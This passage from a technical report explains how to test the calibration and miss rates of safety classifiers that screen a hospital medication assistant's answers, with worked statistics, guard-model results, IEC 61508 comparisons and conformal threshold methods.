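- *Mean calibration*: the average score equals the overall share of unsafe answers. A classifier that scores every answer 0.01 passes this test if 1% of answers are unsafe, although it can't tell any two answers apart.
- *Weak calibration*: on average, the scores are neither too high nor too low, and neither too extreme nor too timid.
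- *Moderate calibration*: of the answers scored 0.10, 10% are unsafe, and the same holds at every other score.
- *Strong calibration*: the score is right for every possible combination of patient and answer characteristics. Van Calster and colleagues call this utopian. With free text nobody could even check it, since almost every answer is unique.

A threshold based on harms needs moderate calibration, at least for scores near the threshold.

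Statisticians check weak calibration by fitting a straight line between the scores and what happened, using the logarithm of the odds (the odds of a probability *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)):

log odds of being unsafe = intercept + slope × log odds of the score

Ideally the calibration intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, a score of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of 75%, and a score of 1% to an actual risk of about 9%. A hospital that released every output scoring below 1% would be accepting risks of up to about 9%.

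A negative intercept usually means that the scores are too high overall, but *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes a positive intercept as overestimation, so readers should check which convention a study uses.

### Measures that reduce calibration to one number

The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting unsafe as 1 and safe as 0. An unsafe answer scored 0.30 contributes 0.49, and a safe one with the same score contributes 0.09. Lower is better, but the measure reflects both calibration and how well the classifier ranks answers, and a low base rate makes almost any classifier look good. For example, when 1% of answers are unsafe, scoring every answer 0.01 gives a Brier score of 0.0099.

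**Negative log-likelihood** (NLL) penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. An unsafe answer contributes 4.6 to the NLL if the classifier put its probability of being unsafe at 0.01, and 6.9 if it put it at 0.001. The same answer contributes 0.980 and 0.998 to the Brier score, which therefore barely changes when the estimated risk is ten times lower.

**Expected calibration error** (ECE) is the most common calibration measure in deep learning, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). The tester sorts answers into bins by score, often ten of equal width, and finds the gap between the average score and the observed frequency in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A perfect ECE is 0, which a classifier can achieve at a base rate of 1% by scoring every answer 0.01.

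Studies of guard models often compute ECE from the guard's confidence in its verdict instead of from the probability of harm. An answer scored 0.02 then counts as a "safe" verdict with 98% confidence and falls in the same bin as an answer scored 0.98, which is an "unsafe" verdict with 98% confidence.

### Why ten bins cannot test a 1% threshold

The assistant in the earlier example drafts 10,000 answers a week, 100 of them unsafe. Its assumed results at different thresholds imply the following groups:

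| Score | Answers | Unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 8,509 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 1% to 10% | 301 | 12 | 4.0% |
| 10% to 50% | 120 | 27 | 22.5% |
| 50% or more | 70 | 56 | 80% |

With ten equal-width bins, every answer that scores below 10% falls into one bin. That bin holds 9,810 answers, of which 17 (0.17%) are unsafe. If the classifier gave all 9,810 the same score of 0.17%, the bin would add nothing to the expected calibration error (ECE). But a 1% threshold would then release all 17 unsafe answers instead of 5.

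Narrower bins do not solve the problem, because ECE weights each bin by its share of the answers. Suppose a fault gives the 301 answers in the 1% to 10% group a score of 0.4% instead of about 4%. The system again releases 17 unsafe answers a week, more than three times as many as without the fault, but ECE rises by only about 0.001, and most developers would be very pleased with an ECE that low.

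### What to report near the threshold

For a 1% threshold, the most useful evidence is a table like the one above, with narrow score groups on both sides of 1% and, for each group, the number of answers, the number that were unsafe, and a confidence interval for the unsafe rate. If 10 of 1,000 answers scored around 1% are unsafe, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. *Beyond discrimination*, a commentary on a psychiatric prediction score, notes that the reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI recommends mean calibration, the calibration slope and a calibration plot as a minimum. All three can look fine even when the scores around 1% are wrong.

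The table also needs a version for each important group of patients, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose that four in five of the answers scored 1% concern adults, and the rest concern children. If 0.5% of the adult answers and 3% of the child answers are unsafe, the overall rate is exactly 1%, but the threshold is badly wrong for children. The malnutrition study checked a deployed hospital model separately by race, gender, hospital and type of insurance.

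Separate tables for each type of hazard matter for the same reason, and they can show that a probability is unsuitable for a particular hazard. The earlier example put the threshold for a methotrexate frequency error at 0.01%. Among 100,000 answers scored around that level, a tester would expect to find only about ten unsafe ones. Few hospitals could check such a score, so a rule that withholds any daily methotrexate dose would be easier to justify.

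Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve, and add that the effect of prevalence on this number needs more research. In smaller datasets, they consider it defensible to report only the intercept and slope. At a base rate of 1%, finding 200 unsafe answers requires labelling about 20,000 answers, which is two weeks of the assistant's output. Only about 32 of the 200 would score between 0.1% and 10%, so even this much labelling would provide fairly little information about the region around the threshold.

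A hospital can save work by labelling every high-scoring answer and a random tenth of the others, then counting each of the sampled answers ten times. This widens the uncertainty interval at low scores, because each unsafe answer found there counts as ten.

### Moving a score to another base rate

A calibrated score is right only for the mix of safe and unsafe answers on which someone calibrated it. If the base rate changes, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

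new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

Suppose an answer scores 0.30 from a classifier calibrated on a test set with 10% unsafe answers, and the hospital's own rate is 1%.

1. The odds for a score of 0.30 are 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.429.
2. The base-rate odds are 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111 in the test set and 0.01 ÷ 0.99 = 0.0101 at the hospital, 11 times lower.
3. The new odds are 0.429 ÷ 11 = 0.039.
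4. Converted back to a probability, that is 0.039 ÷ 1.039, or about 3.75%.

Without the correction, a pharmacist would think that about one in three such answers is unsafe, when the real figure is about one in 27. The hospital also has to know its own base rate. If it found 10 unsafe answers in a random sample of 1,000, the rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%, and a score of 0.30 would correspond to a probability of between 2% and 7%.

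The correction is larger for guard models because many of their test sets are about half unsafe. The table shows the probability that a score calibrated on such a set corresponds to when the share of unsafe examples is different.

| Score at a 50% base rate | At 10% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |

At a base rate of 1%, a guard that gives a score of 0.99 is right about half the time. The table also weakens the earlier objection to guards that block at 0.50. If such a guard was well calibrated on a balanced set, a score of 0.50 corresponds to a true risk of 1% at this hospital. That is the right threshold when a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless review, so the developer would have chosen a sensible setting by luck.

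The formula assumes that only the proportion of unsafe answers has changed. Unsafe answers must receive the same spread of scores in both places, and so must safe ones. An update to the clinical model can easily break this assumption. In an earlier example, an update cut the easy errors from 90 a week to 10 and left the 10 hard ones. The base rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, so the formula divides the odds by five at every score. But the hard errors tend to score low, and they are as common as before. An answer that scores 1% may still carry a 1% risk after the update, but the formula would lower the estimate to 0.2%.

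Van Calster and colleagues describe a case in which the base-rate formula would have made predictions worse. Researchers developed a model for coronary artery disease on patients of whom 31% had the disease, and others tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The formula would have multiplied every patient's odds by about 1.75, but the model's predictions in Innsbruck were already too high (intercept −1.04) and too extreme (slope 0.63). Re-estimating the model on the Innsbruck data improved its calibration. A hospital should therefore treat the formula as a first guess and check it against its own labelled answers.

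### How well calibrated are guard models?

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) published the first broad study of this question, *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They tested nine open guard models, including three versions of Llama Guard, on 12 public datasets of general harmful content. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for classifying users' prompts and 11.4% for classifying models' responses. Several guard models assigned more than 90% confidence to most of their classifications, whether or not they were correct.

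Calibration also depended on which model wrote the text. Llama Guard 2 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.8% on responses from one language model and 39.4% on responses from another, although some of the response sets were small. A hospital that replaces its clinical model may have to recalibrate its classifier, even if the classifier has not changed.

Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the scores with **temperature scaling**, which divides the log odds of every score by one number, the temperature. With a temperature of 2, a score of 0.99 becomes about 0.91, 0.01 becomes about 0.09, and 0.50 stays the same. Fitted on one small dataset and applied to the others, temperature scaling lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine guards, but by at most 3.3 percentage points. The best-calibrated guard's average ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

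**Contextual calibration** needs no labelled data. The tester gives the guard a blank text, records the probability it assigns to each verdict, and divides those probabilities out of every later score. This lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six guards but raised it on responses for seven of nine. The increases may be due to how large the correction can be. For example, a guard called WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% chance of being safe, and dividing that out turns a 2% chance of "unsafe" into 80%.

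These models are now old, but newer work finds the same overconfidence. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to give the same verdict when someone rewords a text. This cut Llama Guard's ECE by 35% to 40% on one benchmark but left it between 0.23 and 0.29.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general language models and four dedicated guards on seven balanced sets of about 200 items each. Temperature scaling worked far better than it did for Liu and colleagues, cutting the ECE of the general models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. This is probably partly because Hu fitted the temperature on half of the same pooled items, while Liu and colleagues had to carry it over to other datasets. If so, a hospital would do better to recalibrate on its own answers.

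A model could have a low ECE and still miss many harmful items. Among the ranked models in Hu's comparison, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE but missed 54% of harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of only 0.03 on harmful items but 0.73 on harmless ones, because it flagged nearly everything. The dedicated guards had better average calibration than the general models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

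Hu also computes which model has the lowest expected loss at different base rates, and finds that it is OLMo when harmful content is rare. But with 1% harmful content and both errors weighted equally, the formula gives OLMo an expected loss of 0.10 per item, whereas using no moderator would give 0.01. If a miss is weighted 99 times as heavily as a false alarm, OLMo's expected loss rises to 0.63, and Qwen2.5-32B, which misses 8.7% of harmful content, does best at 0.27.

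*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent set of calibration figures. It compares the team's own guard, LLaDA-Guard, with 12 others on sets of general harmful content. LLaDA-Guard tests whether the label "safe" or "unsafe" better explains the text, and converts the result to a probability by assuming that both labels are equally common. In the table, AUPRC measures how well a guard ranks unsafe texts above safe ones, and 1 is perfect.

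| Guard | AUPRC | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.94 | 0.138 | 0.48 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.93 | 0.109 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.93 | 0.088 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.095 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.84 | 0.127 | 1.69 |

Of these five guards, Qwen3Guard is best at ranking but has the worst ECE. Llama Guard 4 has a slightly better ECE but more than three times the NLL, which suggests it made some very confident mistakes. A guard that always output 0.50 would have an NLL of 0.69, so by this measure Llama Guard 4's probabilities were worse than no information.

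Calibration error varies widely between datasets, which the averages do not show. WildGuard's ECE was 0.02 on one set of responses and 0.24 on a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. Medical questions about overdoses and poisons sound dangerous too, so a hospital should not assume the lower figure applies to it.

*ProbGuard: Calibrated Safety Risk Estimation from LLM Output Distributions* (2026) presents a guard designed to output calibrated risks directly. (It is unrelated to the monitor of the same name for household robots.) The researchers evaluated its scores against targets computed from language models' output probabilities. A good result therefore shows that the scores agree with those targets, not that they agree with clinicians' verdicts.

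### Calibration of medical classifiers

There is much less evidence on medical output classifiers. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) presents a medical guard that returns a verdict and a reason, and its headline results are average F1 scores of 82.3% to 87.4%. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct and uses only the verdicts, so it does not measure calibration. The guard's definition of "Unsafe" also includes answers whose safety nobody can confirm from the available information. That rule is sensible for blocking, but a score calibrated to those labels would estimate the chance that an answer is harmful or unconfirmed, while the cost formula requires the chance that it is harmful.

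*EviGen* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts outcomes such as death within a year from a patient's records and writes an explanation. A second model scores each step of the explanation for errors. The researchers recalibrated these scores with Platt scaling (described below), and the system flags any step that scores below a threshold. However, the second model learned from errors that another language model had planted in the explanations. If the errors in the calibration data were also planted, the scores might not be accurate for real errors.

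*Pinocchio* (2026) estimates the chance that a language model's answer is correct and simulates a telehealth service that sends only the most certain answers without review. At a threshold of 0.9, the service would send 27% of answers this way, and 4.1% of those would be wrong. That error rate is consistent with a usable probability, since a calibrated score above 0.9 allows up to 10% errors. But the questions came from medical and general science benchmarks on which 45% of all answers were wrong, and the paper warns against reading the simulation as clinical evidence.

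Calibrating against an AI judge instead of clinicians saves labour but can make every score wrong by the same factor. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on clinical answers with physicians' verdicts. The judge caught 7 of the 8 answers that physicians called unsafe, but it also flagged about four safe answers for every unsafe one it flagged. A classifier perfectly calibrated to such a judge would give scores more than four times too high. This factor is very uncertain because it is based on only eight unsafe answers.

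The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) suggests collecting local calibration data in a "silent mode", in which a judge scores real cases but clinicians do not see the results and care does not change. A hospital could run an output classifier the same way before letting it block anything. Conformal methods choose a threshold that keeps errors below a set rate without needing true probabilities. They also depend on local data, as *CARE* (2026) states of its own thresholds for medical summaries.

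### What recalibration can and cannot repair

**Platt scaling** can stretch or squeeze the scores, as temperature scaling does, but it can also shift them all, so it can correct a wrong average, which temperature scaling cannot do. It fits the same line as the check for weak calibration and uses it to replace each score. With an intercept of −1 and a slope of 0.5, a score of 0.90 becomes about 0.52 and a score of 0.01 becomes about 0.04.

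This difference matters at low base rates because temperature scaling pulls scores towards 0.50. The smallest temperature in Hu's study, 2.7, turns a score of 0.1% into about 7%. A hospital that applied it and kept a 1% threshold would block many harmless answers. Because half of Hu's items were harmful, the hospital would still need to apply the base-rate formula, which lowers the 7% to about 0.08%.

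Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it can work with fairly little data, but it assumes that a straight line describes the error. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), a 2005 comparison found that Platt scaling works well for some kinds of classifier but may introduce errors for random forests (large sets of decision trees) when the calibration set is small.

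**Isotonic regression** drops the straight line and assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It sorts the labelled answers by score and finds the rising staircase that fits them best. If three neighbouring groups of equal size have observed frequencies of 0.1%, 0.5% and 0.3%, the last two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them into one step at 0.4%.

The staircase can follow an error of almost any shape, but it needs more data and can be dangerously wrong at low scores. It assigns a probability of exactly zero to every answer that scores below the lowest-scoring unsafe answer in the calibration set. In the example, the group below 0.1% has 8,509 answers a week, of which one is unsafe. If the calibration set happened to contain no unsafe answer from that group, the staircase would assign zero risk to most of the assistant's output.

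All these corrections can go out of date. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, notes that the established surgical scores gained acceptance partly because their owners kept re-estimating them.

Corrections of this kind cannot repair poor ranking, because they preserve the order of the scores, apart from ties. If an overlooked stroke and a harmless answer about tiredness both score 0.3%, they will still have equal scores after correction. Recalibration would not have fixed the main weakness of the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which was poor ranking. Fitting a separate correction for each type of hazard can change the order of scores between types, but not within a type.

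A hazard missing from the labels is harder to notice. Suppose again that 80 of the 100 unsafe answers each week are omissions, and that the clinicians who labelled the calibration set looked only for wrong statements. Recalibration will then lower the average score to 0.2%, although the true rate of unsafe answers is 1%, and the scores will still pass every calibration check that uses the same labels.

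## How many cases it takes to support a claimed miss rate

A hospital that blocks answers at a fixed threshold doesn't need calibrated scores, but it still needs to know what fraction of unsafe answers get through. It can estimate this by running the classifier on answers that clinicians have already labelled. Only the unsafe answers count towards the miss rate, so a test set of 10,000 answers, 100 of them unsafe, gives a sample size of 100.

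### What a test with no misses supports

If a classifier's true miss rate is *m* and the test has *n* independent unsafe answers, the chance that it catches all of them is (1 − *m*)^*n*. With a miss rate of 5% and 59 unsafe answers, that chance is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. A hospital that sees no misses in 59 such answers can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, a miss rate of at most 5%, because a classifier with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of catching all 59.

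For any *n*, the bound is the value of *m* that solves (1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is close to 3 ÷ *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

The table applies it to the assistant from the earlier example, where 1% of answers are unsafe. It assumes one clinician spends three minutes on each label.

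| Claimed miss rate | Unsafe answers needed, with none missed | Random answers to label | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5,900 | 295 hours |
| 1% | 299 | about 30,000 | about 1,500 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 300,000 | about 15,000 hours |

The last row uses up 30 weeks of the assistant's entire output and more than eight years of one clinician's working time.

Sona's crisis label caught all 58 crisis dialogues, but under this rule that result supports only a claim that it misses no more than about 5% of such dialogues.

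The calculation also assumes that the hospital tests one classifier once. Suppose a developer tries ten classifiers, each with a true miss rate of exactly 5%, on separate sets of 59 unsafe answers. There is a 39% chance that at least one classifier catches all 59, and if the developer reports only that result, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

### When the test finds some misses

Demanding zero misses is hard on good classifiers. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% deserves to pass a test of the 1% claim, yet it has only a 22% chance of catching all 299. A larger test can tolerate a few misses and still support the same claim:

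| Misses found | Unsafe answers needed for 5% | Unsafe answers needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

With 1,049 unsafe answers and up to 5 misses allowed, the good classifier's chance of passing rises to 57%. The hospital should choose the row before the test. If it starts with 59 cases and keeps adding more until the results meet the limit in some row, a bad classifier gets several chances to pass.

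The classifier in the running example misses 5 of 100 unsafe answers. If those numbers came from a test, the exact 95% interval for the true miss rate would be 1.6% to 11.3%. At 100 unsafe answers a week, that range means an average of about 2 to 11 released each week. A measured miss rate of 5% does not support the earlier example's safety-case claim that the classifier releases "no more than 5%" of unsafe answers. At 95% confidence, 5 misses in 100 support a limit of about 10%.

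### Enriched samples

Labelling 30,000 answers to find 299 unsafe ones is slow, so testers often enrich the sample by including more unsafe answers than random selection would.

The easiest source of unsafe answers is the set the classifier has already stopped, which reviewers read anyway, but it contains no misses. In the example, this set holds 95 unsafe answers a week, and all the misses are among the 9,509 released answers.

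Suppose that for ten weeks the hospital uses the reviewers' labels on all 4,910 stopped answers and also labels a random tenth of the released ones. It can expect to find 950 unsafe answers that the classifier caught and 5 that it missed, each representing ten misses among all released answers. The 95% interval is then about 16 to 117 for the true number of misses and 1.7% to 11% for the miss rate. Although the hospital has found 955 unsafe answers, it knows the miss rate hardly any better than if it had found 5 misses in a random sample of 100 unsafe answers, because the precision depends mostly on how many misses it finds.

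Looking where misses are likely helps more. In the example, the 1,000 answers a week that score between 0.1% and 1% contain four of the five misses, so labelling them all finds most of the misses for about a tenth of the work of labelling every released answer. The other 8,509 answers score below 0.1%. If the hospital labels 300 of these at random and finds nothing unsafe, then by the rule of three the unsafe rate among them could still be 1%, or 85 unsafe answers a week. Any type of error that the classifier never learned to recognise would probably be in this group, so a small sample there gives little reassurance.

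Another form of enrichment gives each hazard the same number of cases. One test set that Wu and colleagues at Duke used for their rule-based supervisor has 200 synthetic scenarios, 25 in each of eight categories such as medication safety and failure to recognise an emergency. Equal numbers ensure that the test covers rare hazards, but they can distort the overall miss rate. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of unsafe answers in one category and 2% in each of the other seven. A balanced test set would give an overall miss rate of about 4%. If the difficult category makes up half of the unsafe answers at a hospital, the miss rate there is 11%.

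If the mix of unsafe answers in the sample differs from the mix in real use, the tester can weight each category by its real share, if those shares are known. Weighting doesn't add precision, so with 25 unsafe answers in a category and no misses, the upper limit on that category's miss rate is still about 11%. Weighting also doesn't help if testers added planted errors that are easier to spot than the clinical model's own.

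### Cases that share a patient

The formulas apply to independent cases. Ten drafts about the same patient can all depend on the same missing allergy record, so a classifier that misses one of them will probably miss several.

The largest test of the Duke supervisor used 2,935 scenarios from 645 encounters, or about 4.6 per encounter. It found zero violations with handoff, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.10% on the violation rate if the scenarios are independent. Wu and colleagues describe standard intervals but no adjustment for scenarios that share an encounter.

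Statisticians usually make the adjustment by dividing the sample size by a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (average cases per cluster − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. The formula is approximate, and it is less accurate when clusters differ greatly in size.

| Correlation within an encounter (ρ) | Effective number of scenarios | Upper limit for the violation rate |
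|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,935 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | about 2,170 | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | about 1,060 | 0.28% |
| 1 | 645 | 0.47% |

A run of zeros gives no information about ρ, so a cautious reader would use the last row. Here the adjustment is less than a factor of five, but it could be far larger in a chatbot test that takes hundreds of messages from each of a few dozen users.

The encounters also came from only three hospital sites. If performance varies between hospitals as much as it did for the Epic Sepsis Model, a claim about a fourth hospital depends more on those three sites than on the number of scenarios.

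### Comparing a miss rate with IEC 61508

Suppose a hospital does all this and establishes a miss rate of 5%. Functional safety has a numerical scale for deciding whether that is good. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the most demanding. Each level has two ranges, depending on how often the safety function has to act:

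| Level | Low demand: probability of a dangerous failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The low-demand column applies only to systems that face no more than one demand a year, such as an emergency shutdown that a plant hardly ever needs. For the medication assistant, every unsafe draft is a demand, and there are 100 a week, so the column doesn't apply even though a 5% miss rate seems to fit its level 1.

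The high-demand column therefore applies. The classifier releases 5 unsafe answers in a 168-hour week, so it fails about 0.03 times an hour. The upper limit for level 1 is 0.00001 failures an hour, about 3,000 times lower.

This gap comes from the demand rate. In *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, the equipment maker Omron reprints IEC text that gives the low-demand formula as hazard rate = demand rate × average probability of failure on demand. At one demand a year and a failure probability of 0.1, the highest that level 1 allows, the hazard gets through about once in ten years. The hourly limit of 0.00001 is equivalent to about once in 11 years, so the two columns set roughly the same limit at that demand rate. At 5,200 demands a year and a 5% miss rate, the hazard gets through 260 times a year.

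The formula also applies only if the protection is sufficiently independent of what it protects. According to Omron, failures with a common cause raise the hazard rate. A classifier built on the same language model as the clinical model could have such failures.

#### What the hour should count

The hour is usually easy to define for industrial equipment, because one safety function protects one machine. For an assistant that answers thousands of people at once, it can be defined in several ways. If it is an hour of the hospital's time, the rate is 0.03. If it is an hour of someone reading an answer, at three minutes each, the 10,000 answers take 500 hours and the rate is 0.01. A developer could also argue that each answer guides a different patient for a week, which gives 1.68 million patient-hours and a rate of about 0.000003, within level 1.

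All three figures describe the same 5 unsafe answers. The patient-hour figure is a fair basis for judging the risk to one patient, but it would still be about 0.000003 if the assistant served ten times as many people and released 50 unsafe answers a week. A hospital that wants to know how often its system endangers anyone should count unsafe answers per hospital-hour. The hospital should choose the unit before it knows the result, and the tolerable rate has to use the same unit.

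An unsafe answer does not always cause harm, because a pharmacist may notice the error or the patient may ignore the advice. If 1 in 100 released unsafe answers led to serious injury, there would be between two and three injuries a year, or 0.0003 an hour, which is still 30 times the level 1 limit. A safety case can count the pharmacist as a safeguard, but it needs evidence that the pharmacist catches the kinds of errors the classifier misses.

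IEC 61508 does not determine which level a medication assistant needs. Omron reprints IEC's statement that the standard sets no integrity requirement for any particular application. A hospital could reasonably conclude that level 1 is the wrong target for advice that a clinician always checks, but it still could not call a 5% miss rate "level 1 performance".

#### Design faults and the limits of the numbers

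Meeting the target failure rate would not be enough either, because the standard covers two types of failure. Random hardware failures, such as a worn relay, occur at rates that engineers can estimate. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or software, and recur whenever the same conditions do. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It therefore requires measures to avoid and control design faults, and lets a developer claim the target failure rate only after meeting all the requirements. Higher levels have stricter requirements as well as lower target failure rates.

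A frozen classifier's misses are systematic because it gives the same text the same score every time. Testing can estimate how often the texts it misses come up, but it does not replace work on design faults. For a learned classifier, much of that work has no established methods.

The draft makes this explicit for AI. It sorts software into technology classes that correspond to those in ISO/IEC TR 5469. It applies to class I software, which existing methods can cover, and to class II software only together with the extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it extends the integrity levels only to the hardware that runs the software. A learned classifier could be class II at best.

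The second edition, from 2010, is still in force. IEC lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on the third, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

### Failure rates too low to test

The assistant would need a miss rate of about 1 in 60,000 to meet the level 1 limit in hospital hours. Supporting that rate with a test that has no misses takes about 180,000 unsafe answers, which the assistant would need 34 years to produce.

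Safety researchers recognised this problem long before language models. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the target for the most critical aircraft software, a failure probability of about one in a billion per hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and running many copies in parallel doesn't shorten the test nearly enough. They also rejected extrapolating from the falling failure rate as developers fix bugs, because that still needs far too much testing. Nor did they accept combining several independently written programs and multiplying their failure rates. That requires proof that the programs fail independently, which takes as much testing at such low rates as measuring the failure rate directly.

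Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a Bayesian method, in which an assessor updates a prior belief about the failure rate with test results. An assessor who starts with no preference among failure rates, and then sees the system run for some period without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running equally long again without failing. For the medication assistant, suppose the assessor initially considers every miss rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After 299 unsafe answers with no misses, the chance that the classifier also catches the next 300, which will arrive within three weeks, is 50%.

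These arguments are about extremely low miss rates. They mean that anyone who claims a rate of 1 in 60,000 for a classifier is relying on something other than tests. Testing a claim of 5% or 1% is still quite feasible.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood and others developed in later work, is a partial answer. Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, from its design or earlier versions. A standard Bayesian calculation would require them to turn this knowledge into a complete probability distribution over possible miss rates, which nobody can do honestly. The conservative method requires only one or two statements, such as "we are 80% sure that the miss rate is no more than 0.1%". It then uses the least favourable distribution consistent with those statements.

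Suppose the claim is a miss rate of at most 1%. The least favourable distribution puts the 80% at exactly 0.1% and the other 20% just above 1%, where a bad classifier has the best chance of surviving the test. After *n* unsafe answers with no misses, the remaining confidence in the claim is at least

(0.8 × 0.999^*n*) ÷ (0.8 × 0.999^*n* + 0.2 × 0.99^*n*)

This reaches 95% at *n* = 173, compared with 299 when the assessor uses no prior evidence. (The two percentages have different meanings. This one is a degree of belief in the claim, while the earlier one describes how often a bad classifier would pass.) The saving depends entirely on the prior confidence:

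| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1% | Unsafe answers needed, with none missed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |

Prior confidence of 90% may be modest for a dose rule with a specification and a proof, but it is much harder to justify for a scored classifier. The most accurate guard in MedGuardBench missed 4% of unsafe prescriptions, so an assessor who knew only that a new classifier was of the same type should have prior confidence nearer the bottom row. At that level, the method requires more testing than the simple rule. This will seem right to both critics and supporters only if they agree on the prior, so a safety case that uses the method has to show where the prior confidence came from.

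### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The tests so far assume that someone has already set the threshold. A hospital can also use labelled unsafe answers to choose the threshold. Two methods do this with a mathematical guarantee and without assumptions about how the classifier works.

**Conformal risk control** keeps the average miss rate at or below a target α. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove the guarantee for any bounded loss that can only fall as the system becomes stricter. For yes-or-no misses, the hospital scores *n* unsafe answers and takes the highest threshold at which

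(misses + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 100 unsafe answers and a target miss rate of 5%, the classifier may miss 4, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If the next unsafe answer comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in a ranking with the other 100. The classifier misses it only if it lands in one of the bottom five places, which has a probability of 5 ÷ 101, or 4.95%.

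If many hospitals each chose a threshold from their own 100 unsafe answers, their true miss rates would average just under 5%. But any one hospital would have a 44% chance of a true miss rate above 5%, and a 9% chance of one above 8%.

A medical test of the method shows this spread. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to software that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a target of missing at most 10% of the polyp area. They set the threshold on 1,000 images, checked it on 781 others, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The average miss rate was 9.87%, as the theory predicts, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The measured rate therefore probably exceeded 10% in more than four splits out of ten, partly from chance in the 781 images. Because the target concerns area, software that misses a tenth of every polyp and software that misses one polyp in ten completely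 could both meet it, although the second is much more dangerous.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a guarantee about the specific threshold the hospital chooses. For each candidate threshold, the method tests the hypothesis that the miss rate is above α, and accepts the threshold only if the data reject that hypothesis. With 95% confidence, the true miss rate at the chosen threshold is at most α.

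When a hospital tests many candidate thresholds, one could pass by luck. The standard correction divides the permitted 5% error among them. With ten candidates, each would need a p-value of 0.005 or less, but even a test with no misses on 100 unsafe answers gives 0.006, so none could pass. The paper therefore recommends fixed-sequence testing where the order is clear in advance. The hospital tests the strictest threshold first, then looser ones, and stops at the first failure, which lets it test each threshold at the full 5% level.

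With 100 unsafe answers and a target miss rate of 5%, a classifier can miss one and still pass an exact binomial test (p = 0.037), but not two (p = 0.118). The paper's own general-purpose formula, which also works for partial losses, is more conservative. It gives p = 0.084 for one miss, so the classifier would have to catch all 100 to pass.

| Unsafe answers available | Misses permitted by conformal risk control | Misses permitted by Learn Then Test (exact test) |
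|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | no threshold qualifies |
| 59 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 38 |

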